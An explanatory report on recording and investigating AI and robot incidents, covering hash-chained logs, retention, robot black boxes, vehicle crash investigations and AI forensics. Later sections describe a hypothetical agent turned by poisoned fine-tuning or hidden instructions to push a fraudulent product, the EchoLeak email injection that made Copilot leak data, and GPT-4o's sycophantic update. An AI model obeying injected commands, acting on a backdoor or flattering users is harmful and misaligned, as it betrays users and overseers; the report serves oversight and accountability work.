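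Researchers disagree about whether to keep the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act. Ezell and colleagues consider these reasoning traces useful for investigating every kind of cause they list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deliberately leaves them out, arguing that they vary between models, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. It instead records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed, together with the documents, code and other agents involved.

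Those are good reasons to restrict access to the traces, but weaker reasons to discard them. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions as well as its actions, including which plans it rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced it. A list of completed actions will often omit both. The traces may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its output, so a reviewer should treat them as leads rather than proof. When several agents share a task, each agent's log covers only part of the work, so whoever runs the software that coordinates them also has to keep their logs consistent.

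Records of human approval need particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on record for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows that something happened in the chat window, but not that a person approved the email. Zhao recommends that a system outside the agent's control record permission for the exact action. Even that record would not show what the employee understood when approving the email.

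From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, but Zhao notes that the relevant article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A firm could therefore keep extensive logs and still lack the records needed to settle one.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

None of these records is worth much if the organisation under review can quietly edit them. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint called a hash, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

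hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ∥ means joining the two end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose the council's log had five entries, each reduced to a two-digit number. A toy hash function could join the previous hash to the new entry and take the remainder after dividing by 97. If h₀ is 00 and the first two entries are 12 and 14, the first hash is the remainder of 0012, which is 12, and the second is the remainder of 1214, which is 50.

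| i | What the entry records | eᵢ | hᵢ | hᵢ if entry 3 becomes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software runs model version 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | It recommends 14 hours | 14 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | The caseworker views the file for 9 seconds | 09 | 62 | 46 |
| 4 | The caseworker approves 14 hours | 14 | 06 | 55 |
| 5 | The rota program removes 18 hours of visits | 18 | 36 | 86 |

After the woman's death, a manager changes the 9 seconds to 90. If the manager leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the third one will get 46 instead of the 62 in the log. If the manager also recalculates the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, the chain is consistent again, and the only remaining sign of the change is that it ends in 86 instead of 36. If the council holds the only copy, nobody else can know that it ever ended in 36. But if the council had sent that number to a regulator on the day of the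 decision, the regulator could detect the forgery without having read any of the entries beforehand.

With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could soon find other entries that also led to 36. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make that search infeasible. Bindschaedler and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues both use SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several designs by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later hash to check it against. These results overstate the protection a chain provides, since a forger who recalculated every later hash would have gone undetected at all ten positions. The chain also caught none of the forks, in which someone keeps two internally consistent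 histories and shows them to different people. When the researchers regularly published fingerprints of the log on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, they could detect every fork.

Auditors cannot confirm that a log is complete just by replaying its hash chain, because a chain with its last ten entries missing still replays correctly. Ojewale and colleagues, however, claim that replay can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. Because replay misses this kind of truncation, their suggestion of depositing evidence with an outside timestamping service is more important than it may look. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator, even if anyone can check it for tampering.

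The outsider could be a regulator or an auditor that the council and its supplier agree on, and a daily email containing the fingerprint might be enough. They could also use a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues see the strongest case for one where the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral to trust. They estimate that publishing a fingerprint after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. How often the council and its supplier send the fingerprint matters more than where they send it, because someone can still rewrite any entries added since the last fingerprint.

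A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it cannot show that the log was complete or accurate when written, even if someone outside holds a copy of the final hash. If nobody had logged how long the caseworker viewed the file, the four remaining entries would still form a valid chain, ending in 25. If the software had wrongly recorded 90 seconds from the start, the chain would have ended in 86, and the regulator would hold 86 as evidence that the log was unaltered.

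Zhao proves that an agent's log cannot, by itself, show that no entries are missing. The argument compares two versions of March that are identical except that in one, the agent sent an unauthorised email and did not log it. The log is the same in both, so anyone who relies on it alone must reach the same verdict about both months and can never safely conclude that every email was authorised. Signing the log does not help, because the signatures would be valid in both cases. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

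The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. In Zhao's example, the agent's log lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. For the council, the agency that sends carers to people's homes probably has its own record of visits. A second record helps only if the system cannot bypass it. Even then, a discrepancy may need further explanation, since the fourth email, for instance, might have come from a person using the same account.

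### Privacy, cost and how long to keep records

The records that would help the brother contain his sister's medical history and information about the caseworker. An entry showing nine seconds is evidence of an unrealistic workload, but it is also a way of spying on an employee. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may interest police and surveillance programmes, and could do harm if they leak. The records may also attract thieves.

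Storage is a smaller obstacle for a system like the council's. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a fully protected log took up 512 bytes per event. If each recommendation produced five events, a caseworker who approved sixty recommendations a day, 250 days a year, would generate about 38 megabytes annually. But that log contains fingerprints of retrieved documents, not the documents themselves. Keeping whole files, old models and every step of long agent runs takes much more space, and somebody then has to search it all.

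Researchers disagree about how much to keep. Ojewale and colleagues would minimise personal content and favour metadata, such as times and versions, over raw text. Ezell and colleagues would store complete inputs and outputs by default, then redact them for ordinary incident reports. Complete records are better for serious harm to an individual, because metadata would rarely show that a medical file was wrong, but they also make a security failure more damaging.

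AI providers have often deleted customer data by default. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the company stored nothing by default unless the law required it. These terms can change, so a deployer should read its current contract before relying on a provider's logs. Under zero retention, a deployer can still keep its own copy of inputs and outputs, but it cannot copy what it never sees, such as the provider's internal filters.

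Ezell and colleagues propose graduated retention as a compromise. Companies would keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needed further investigation. The initial period would be longer where harm is more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Ezell and colleagues accept that full investigation may be impossible under zero-retention contracts, and suggest strict limits on who can have one.

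A log can delete personal data without breaking its hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that encrypts personal content and can later erase it while keeping the entry, so the chain still verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues would instead destroy the keys that decrypt the content. In their design, deleting the key to one event is not enough, because anyone with the key to its batch can derive it again. They leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In either design, a reviewer can confirm after the erasure that an entry existed but can no longer read it.

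Graduated retention also depends on somebody reporting the harm in time. The woman fell three weeks after the caseworker approved the cut. If the supplier deleted its logs after 30 days, the brother would have had little more than a week to suspect the software, persuade the council to take him seriously and get it to alert the supplier. A council could avoid this deadline by keeping its own copy of each recommendation, and of everything the software read, while the decision remained in force and for a reasonable period afterwards.

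## What have recorders in robots and cars shown after accidents?

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and many cars now carry simpler ones. Researchers have proposed similar recorders for robots and tested them in staged accidents. Investigators and lawyers have used data from automated cars after real deaths. These cases are some of the best evidence of what a good record can settle, and of what can go wrong even when one exists.

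### The ethical black box

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could discover how and why it caused an accident. This "ethical black box" does not judge the robot's ethics. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, explain that they chose the name because not having such a box would be unethical.

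A robot has sensors, software that makes decisions and motors that carry them out. The box records data from all three. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, Winfield and colleagues would record camera images, sound, screen touches, and the robot's joint positions, speech, battery level, internet connection and location.

Like a flight recorder, the box puts a time on every entry and overwrites the oldest entries when it is full. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep only 30 seconds. The main difference is that the box should also record the decisions the robot's software makes, ideally with the reasons for them. Flight recorders log autopilot settings, such as the selected altitude, but a robot's software also has to work out what is in front of the robot and what to do about it.

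A draft open standard followed in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022). A social robot is one that interacts with people. The draft describes a software module that holds three types of record:

- One "meta data" record names the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it, with contact details.
- One "data data" record gives the number of entries in the box and the dates of the oldest and newest.
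- Many "robot data" records hold the readings themselves, such as motor positions, camera images and a user's commands. A decision field can hold a code and a reason, for example "obstacle detected" when the robot turns left.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly.

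The draft has important gaps for a review after serious harm. The decision field and all the sensor and motor fields are optional, so a robot could comply while recording nothing about why it moved. Each record includes a checksum, a short value calculated from its contents that can reveal accidental damage, but the draft doesn't require a hash chain or outside copy that would expose a deliberate edit.

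Overwriting could also be a problem. If each camera image took up 300 kilobytes, one image every ten seconds would fill a gigabyte in about nine hours. If a robot with that much storage knocked someone over in the evening and kept running until a neighbour called the next morning, it might already have erased its record of the accident. These faults are forgivable in a first draft that invited comments, but a manufacturer that followed it exactly could still leave an investigator with very little evidence.

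### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, tested the box by staging accidents with real robots. In July 2022 five volunteers acted out an accident involving a Pepper care robot. Two experts, one in accident investigation and one in robot safety, inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs. According to the project, they correctly worked out the robot's role in the accident.

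The project's 2024 test involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to make lifting easier. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. The recorder was meant to store 12 readings once a second. Six covered electrical signals from the wearer's upper-arm muscles and the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

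In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's strength to push him, which Paul denies. After Mike goes home, Paul ignores advice to take a break and resumes lifting without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. His manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

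Volunteers played most of the parts and improvised their lines. They knew only their own roles, except for the man playing Paul, whom the researchers briefed fully for his safety. The two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing what type of robot was involved but nothing about the story. They examined the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed Paul, Mike, a supervisor, the manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative, and then read the log.

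The investigators solved the second accident with high confidence. Every reading in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which pointed to a complete loss of power. The researchers had disconnected the power as part of the plan. Without the log, the investigators would have had to choose between Paul's account and his manager's theory. They also blamed Paul's decision to work unsupervised, which they learned about from witnesses.

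The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have. But they had little confidence in this conclusion because an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing any muscle signals that day. Even without the fault, the recorder might have missed a quick shove, since it took only one reading a second.

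The paper's claim that the zeros are "clear and unambiguous evidence" of power loss is too strong, because a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder has failed. For this reason, the paper rightly recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. The log was convincing evidence of power loss only together with Paul's account of a machine that froze and the paramedic's difficulty in moving his arm.

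The investigators found the data hard to interpret. They wanted an exoskeleton expert on the team and software to plot or play back the readings. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions, but they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive but incomplete.

These tests show that outsiders can use such a recorder, but they provide little evidence of how often it would help. Each investigation had only two investigators, and no second team worked without the log for comparison. The researchers who proposed the recorder also designed the exoskeleton accident, and they chose a cause that the recorder was well suited to detect. The manufacturer cooperated, and nobody faced a lawsuit or the loss of a job, whereas companies and witnesses in real accidents have much more to lose.

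### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the agency a large set of data and, at its request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

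| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
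| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
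| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

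Another design choice affected what the car did in the last second. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking. If the operator had not taken over by then, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

The log records when each classification changed and when the system suppressed braking, but not why a new classification erased the woman's history or why Uber wanted the one-second delay. Investigators needed Uber's account of its own design to learn the reasons. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists a group of one NTSB investigator, a chief of staff from Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director.

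Investigators could check part of Uber's data independently. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's control modules had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. Where the two sets of data overlapped, they matched on how the car had moved. Volvo's data is the kind of second record that Zhao recommends for agents. But the NTSB could not check the classifications against Volvo's data, so it depended on Uber's system for those.

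Other records contradicted the operator. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

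The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It also looked at how Uber managed the people who were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. For that part of the report, it relied much more on interviews, policies and company documents than on the car's data.

Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The company could check in-car videos for phone use, and by doing so it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. But it checked infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash, although she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

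Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But a British research organisation also restaged the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

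The NTSB concluded that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It found that the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing had also contributed.

At the draft robot standard's suggested rate of one sensor reading every two seconds, a recorder would have captured two or three readings between the first detection and the impact, and missed most of the repeated reclassifications that explain so much about the crash. The standard is for robots that move far more slowly than cars, but even a slow robot can drop or crush something in under two seconds.

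### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had good records of its worst accident, but got into difficulty over what it told regulators about them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

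Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, but internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected regulators to see it in the video.

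A bad connection is a poor excuse, because anyone who knew that the car had dragged someone 20 feet could have said so. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and a bad connection can't explain that omission.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it admitted in a separate criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

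A tamper-proof log would not have prevented this, because nobody needed to alter the data. The company had the full record, while its regulators depended on the company's summary. The omission would have been much harder if regulators had automatically received a copy of the record, or if a rule had required companies to hand over the raw video and sensor data as well as a description of the crash.

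### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but relies on the driver to pay attention. McGee bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

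The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data Autopilot had collected before the crash. Tesla said for years that it did not have the key data, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. The lawyers' experts eventually obtained a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer, and a hacker they had hired recovered the data. It showed that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the package on its servers. The company denied hiding the data on purpose and blamed mistakes.

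The recovered data gave the lawyers evidence of what the car's cameras and software had detected before the impact. Until then, they had much less evidence to counter Tesla's argument that the driver alone was to blame. The data also made Tesla's handling of the evidence an issue at the trial. It is unclear how much either point influenced the verdict, since jurors also heard about Autopilot's design and how Tesla had promoted it.

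In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In July 2026 the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (about $129 million). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

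An investigation can also support a manufacturer's account. In another case, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A company that expects its system to be blameless therefore has a reason to keep good data.

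### Why vehicles are the easier case

A car crash is hard to miss and happens at a known moment. The Tempe collision was evident without a study of thousands of residents, and the most important data covered less than six seconds. The council's care software caused harm over three weeks, through a letter and some cancelled visits. A reviewer would have to go back further, to an old medical file and perhaps to the training data, so a recorder that keeps only 30 seconds, or even 25 hours, would not be enough.

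Vehicles also leave physical evidence. Four days after the Tempe crash, police drove the same car slowly towards the scene at the same time of night, while an officer in dark clothes stood near the woman's path with a bicycle. The officer driving could see the other officer from 637 feet away. Investigators also tested the car's brakes and worked out that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators can't revisit the council's decision in a comparable way once its supplier has deleted the spring model. If a language-model agent deletes files or sends a damaging email, the effects may be visible, but the next update can remove the conditions that produced them.

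The NTSB had legal authority and long experience investigating aircraft accidents when it arrived in Tempe. Winfield and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Britain had no equivalent investigator for accidents involving social robots, and doubted that England's care regulator or Britain's workplace safety regulator had the expertise to investigate them. Similarly, the brother could complain to the council, but no specialist team would come to secure the software company's records.

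He would also lack the luck of the Benavides family, whose lawyers could get at the missing data because part of Tesla's system was inside the wrecked car. The council's software probably runs on a server belonging to its supplier or a cloud company, so if the supplier said it had no data, there would be no computer in his sister's kitchen for an expert to examine.

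## How do investigators reconstruct an AI incident?

The NTSB has decades of practice investigating crashes, but most other AI incidents have no established procedure for investigation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes one based on how investigators examine computers after a crime, in which they collect, preserve and analyse evidence, then report what they found. How much investigators can do at each step depends mostly on their access. White-box access covers the model's weights and training records, grey-box access covers the logs and settings of the deployed system, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In practice, investigators often have only part of what a level covers, such as the logs but not the system prompt.

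Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the procedure with an invented financial advice firm that uses another company's AI agent. The agent reads the firm's stored documents and clients' histories, and can carry out transactions that pass automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction nobody authorised.

The incident has several plausible causes. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares a model for a particular job. A false document may have got into the firm's files, or a message may have contained hidden instructions. The provider may have changed the model. The controls on transactions may also have been too weak.

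### One incident, three investigations

The provider, the firm and an outside regulator each investigate the same event, but they can establish quite different things about it.

| Step | Provider (white-box) | Advice firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, as well as deployment records | Logs, prompts, client histories, stored documents, and records of the agent's actions and the policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
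| Preservation | Copies and signs the weights and fine-tuning data | Freezes the document store and exports records with hashes and times | Saves transcripts and the reported version name, then learns that the provider has updated the model |
| Analysis | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | Finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and that the policy checks ran as configured | Shows with a substitute model that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it |
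| Confidence in the finding | High | Medium | Low |

The firm then files an incident report that rates its confidence in each claim separately. It has high confidence that the fine-tuning was poisoned, medium confidence in its account of what happened in the deployed system, and low confidence in the behaviour that outsiders observed, because the model has since changed. Separate ratings are a good choice because a single overall rating would make the weak claims look stronger than they are, or the strong ones weaker.

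The "high" rating seems generous. Methods that link a model's output to particular training examples are approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results as indicators rather than automatic proof. The provider is also investigating its own product. Its finding in the example is easier to believe because it counts against the provider, but if the provider had said its fine-tuning data was clean, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked.

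The example also only partly explains the unauthorised transaction. Poisoned fine-tuning could account for the agent recommending the product. But if the policy checks ran as configured and still let the transaction through, the configuration was probably faulty. An investigator would learn more about that from the firm's own settings than from the model's weights, so the investigator with the deepest access to the model may not have the best evidence.

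Investigators also need to consider that there may have been no attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include this possibility in their list of causes, since a model that works exactly as its developers built it can still produce a harmful output. This is probably the most likely explanation in the council's case, and an investigator who looked only for hackers would miss it.

Nobody has yet tested the procedure on a set of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call it a first scaffold rather than a validated standard.

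### What disappears first

Investigators of computer crime have long followed an order of volatility, collecting the evidence that will vanish soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a version for AI systems.

| Order | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the chips that run the model | Very poor, because the next request may overwrite it |
| 2 | The full text the model received, including prompts and retrieved documents | Good only if the software saved it at the time |
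| 3 | Messages in transit between the agent and its tools | Good only if someone was already capturing them |
| 4 | Memory of the server that runs the agent's software | Possible in principle, but the methods are immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually good if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | Good, but its contents keep changing |
| 7 | The agent's saved memory and the record of its actions | Good if the software keeps them |
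| 8 | Model weights | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how developers made the model | Good for the original developer, poor for most others |

An investigator should start with the most volatile evidence within reach, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. A client who notices a strange transaction a week later cannot recover the chips' working memory. The text the model received will also be gone unless someone arranged to save it. The weights and training data probably still exist, and they may be the best evidence of poisoning, but the provider has them. The people an incident affects first therefore tend to be the least able to explain it.

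The order describes how quickly evidence decays if left alone, so it is only a rough guide to urgency. Model weights are near the bottom because they are stable, yet the council's supplier discarded its spring model. A log that the provider will delete on Friday is more urgent than a document store that changes once a month. Investigators should ask on the first day for every deletion date and planned update.

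### Why running it again can mislead

Someone investigating a rented AI model usually has no copy of it to examine repeatedly, unlike a detective who has copied the disk of a seized laptop. The investigator can put the client's question to the agent again, but the new answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the cause of the harm.

Suppose the agent recommended the fraudulent product on 3 June and an investigator repeats the conversation on 20 June. The provider may have updated or retired the model in between without announcing it, and may also route requests to different models without disclosing it. If the agent now gives sensible advice, the investigator cannot tell whether the original model was sound or whether the provider has replaced a faulty one.

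The firm's documents may have changed too. If an employee deleted a false product brochure on 10 June, a rerun on 20 June would wrongly suggest that the document store played no part in the incident. Freezing the store on 20 June is useful because it preserves that day's contents, but the firm would need dated copies or a record of every change to recover the brochure.

An AI system may answer the same question differently even if nothing in the system has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them at random. A question that got a harmful answer can therefore get a safe one a minute later, so one safe rerun does not rule out the model as a cause of the harm. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, can help investigators reproduce the original answer, but the model version,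 settings, documents and state of the tools also have to match.

All this makes it harder to establish the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether it changed. For fixed files such as model weights and training datasets, investigators can follow the usual procedure of hashing the file on receipt, storing it where nobody can alter it, and recording every transfer. For a document store or an agent's memory, they must also record the exact time of the snapshot, because the live version will soon be different.

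But even a perfect chain of custody for the weights would not show that those weights produced the advice on 3 June. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model version, settings, documents and operating conditions that produced it. A provider might, for example, sign a short statement with each answer. The regulator could then establish that the model it was testing was not the one that had advised the client, although it would still be relying on the provider to have signed a true statement.

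### Sorting the causes

Investigators can make better use of evidence when they have some idea of what it might show. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for sorting the causes of an incident. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake.

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to users and tools.
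- Contextual factors come from the circumstances of a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much power or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

The framework divides cognitive errors, the causes closest to the harm, into four kinds. Suppose the advice firm's files contained an official warning about the fraudulent product. The agent might never open the warning, which would be a failure of observation. It might open the warning but think it concerned another product, a failure of understanding. It might summarise the warning correctly and recommend the product anyway, a failure of decision-making. Or it might reject the product and then order it by mistake, a failure of action execution. The client loses the same amount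 in all four cases, but the firm would need a different fix for each.

Most incidents probably involve more than one kind of factor. When hidden text on a web page takes over an agent, the page is a contextual factor and the filter that missed it is a system factor. The categories can also overlap. The training reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever category points to a useful fix. That is reasonable for preventing future incidents but less helpful to a court, which may need to know how much each party contributed to this one.

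The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, the 2025 email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information supports a short account of the incident. Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious input or stop confidential information from going out. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read.

Much of the rest is unclear. Microsoft has not published the design of the scaffolding, so outsiders cannot tell why its defences failed. They also don't know what range of emails would have worked, or whether the cognitive error was one of understanding (the system mistook the hidden commands for the user's) or decision-making (it recognised them and complied). Without documents describing the defences before and after the fix, they cannot judge whether Microsoft removed the underlying cause or blocked only some versions of the attack.

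The entry for EchoLeak in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, describes the flaw in one sentence. It names the product, Copilot, but gives no version number. Microsoft hosts Copilot itself, so outside researchers cannot install an earlier version to test. The entry also includes a June 2025 assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation.

That makes EchoLeak a near miss, or what the OECD calls a hazard, rather than an incident with known victims. A full public explanation might help someone attack a similar product, which is a good reason to show some of the details only to a trusted investigator in private. No such investigation has been made public.

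### When the developer has everything

Even a developer with full access may not be able to find the cause of its own model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

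OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) came out a week after the ChatGPT update it examined. The company had the weights, the training data, the test results and the staff who had made the changes, but it offered only an "early assessment" of the cause. Several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

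Causes that work only in combination are expensive to confirm. OpenAI named three areas of change, "among others". Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight versions of the model (2³). OpenAI already had two, the old model and the failed update, so it would need to train six more. Each further change would double the total. The company would also need a reliable test for sycophancy, which its pre-release checks did not include.

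OpenAI was much more certain about how it had decided to release the model. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". That admission may be more useful than a complete account of the reward signals to someone who wants to know who was responsible.

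A later investigation, into why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, got further. The Decoder reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. OpenAI says the work also gave its researchers new tools for auditing models.

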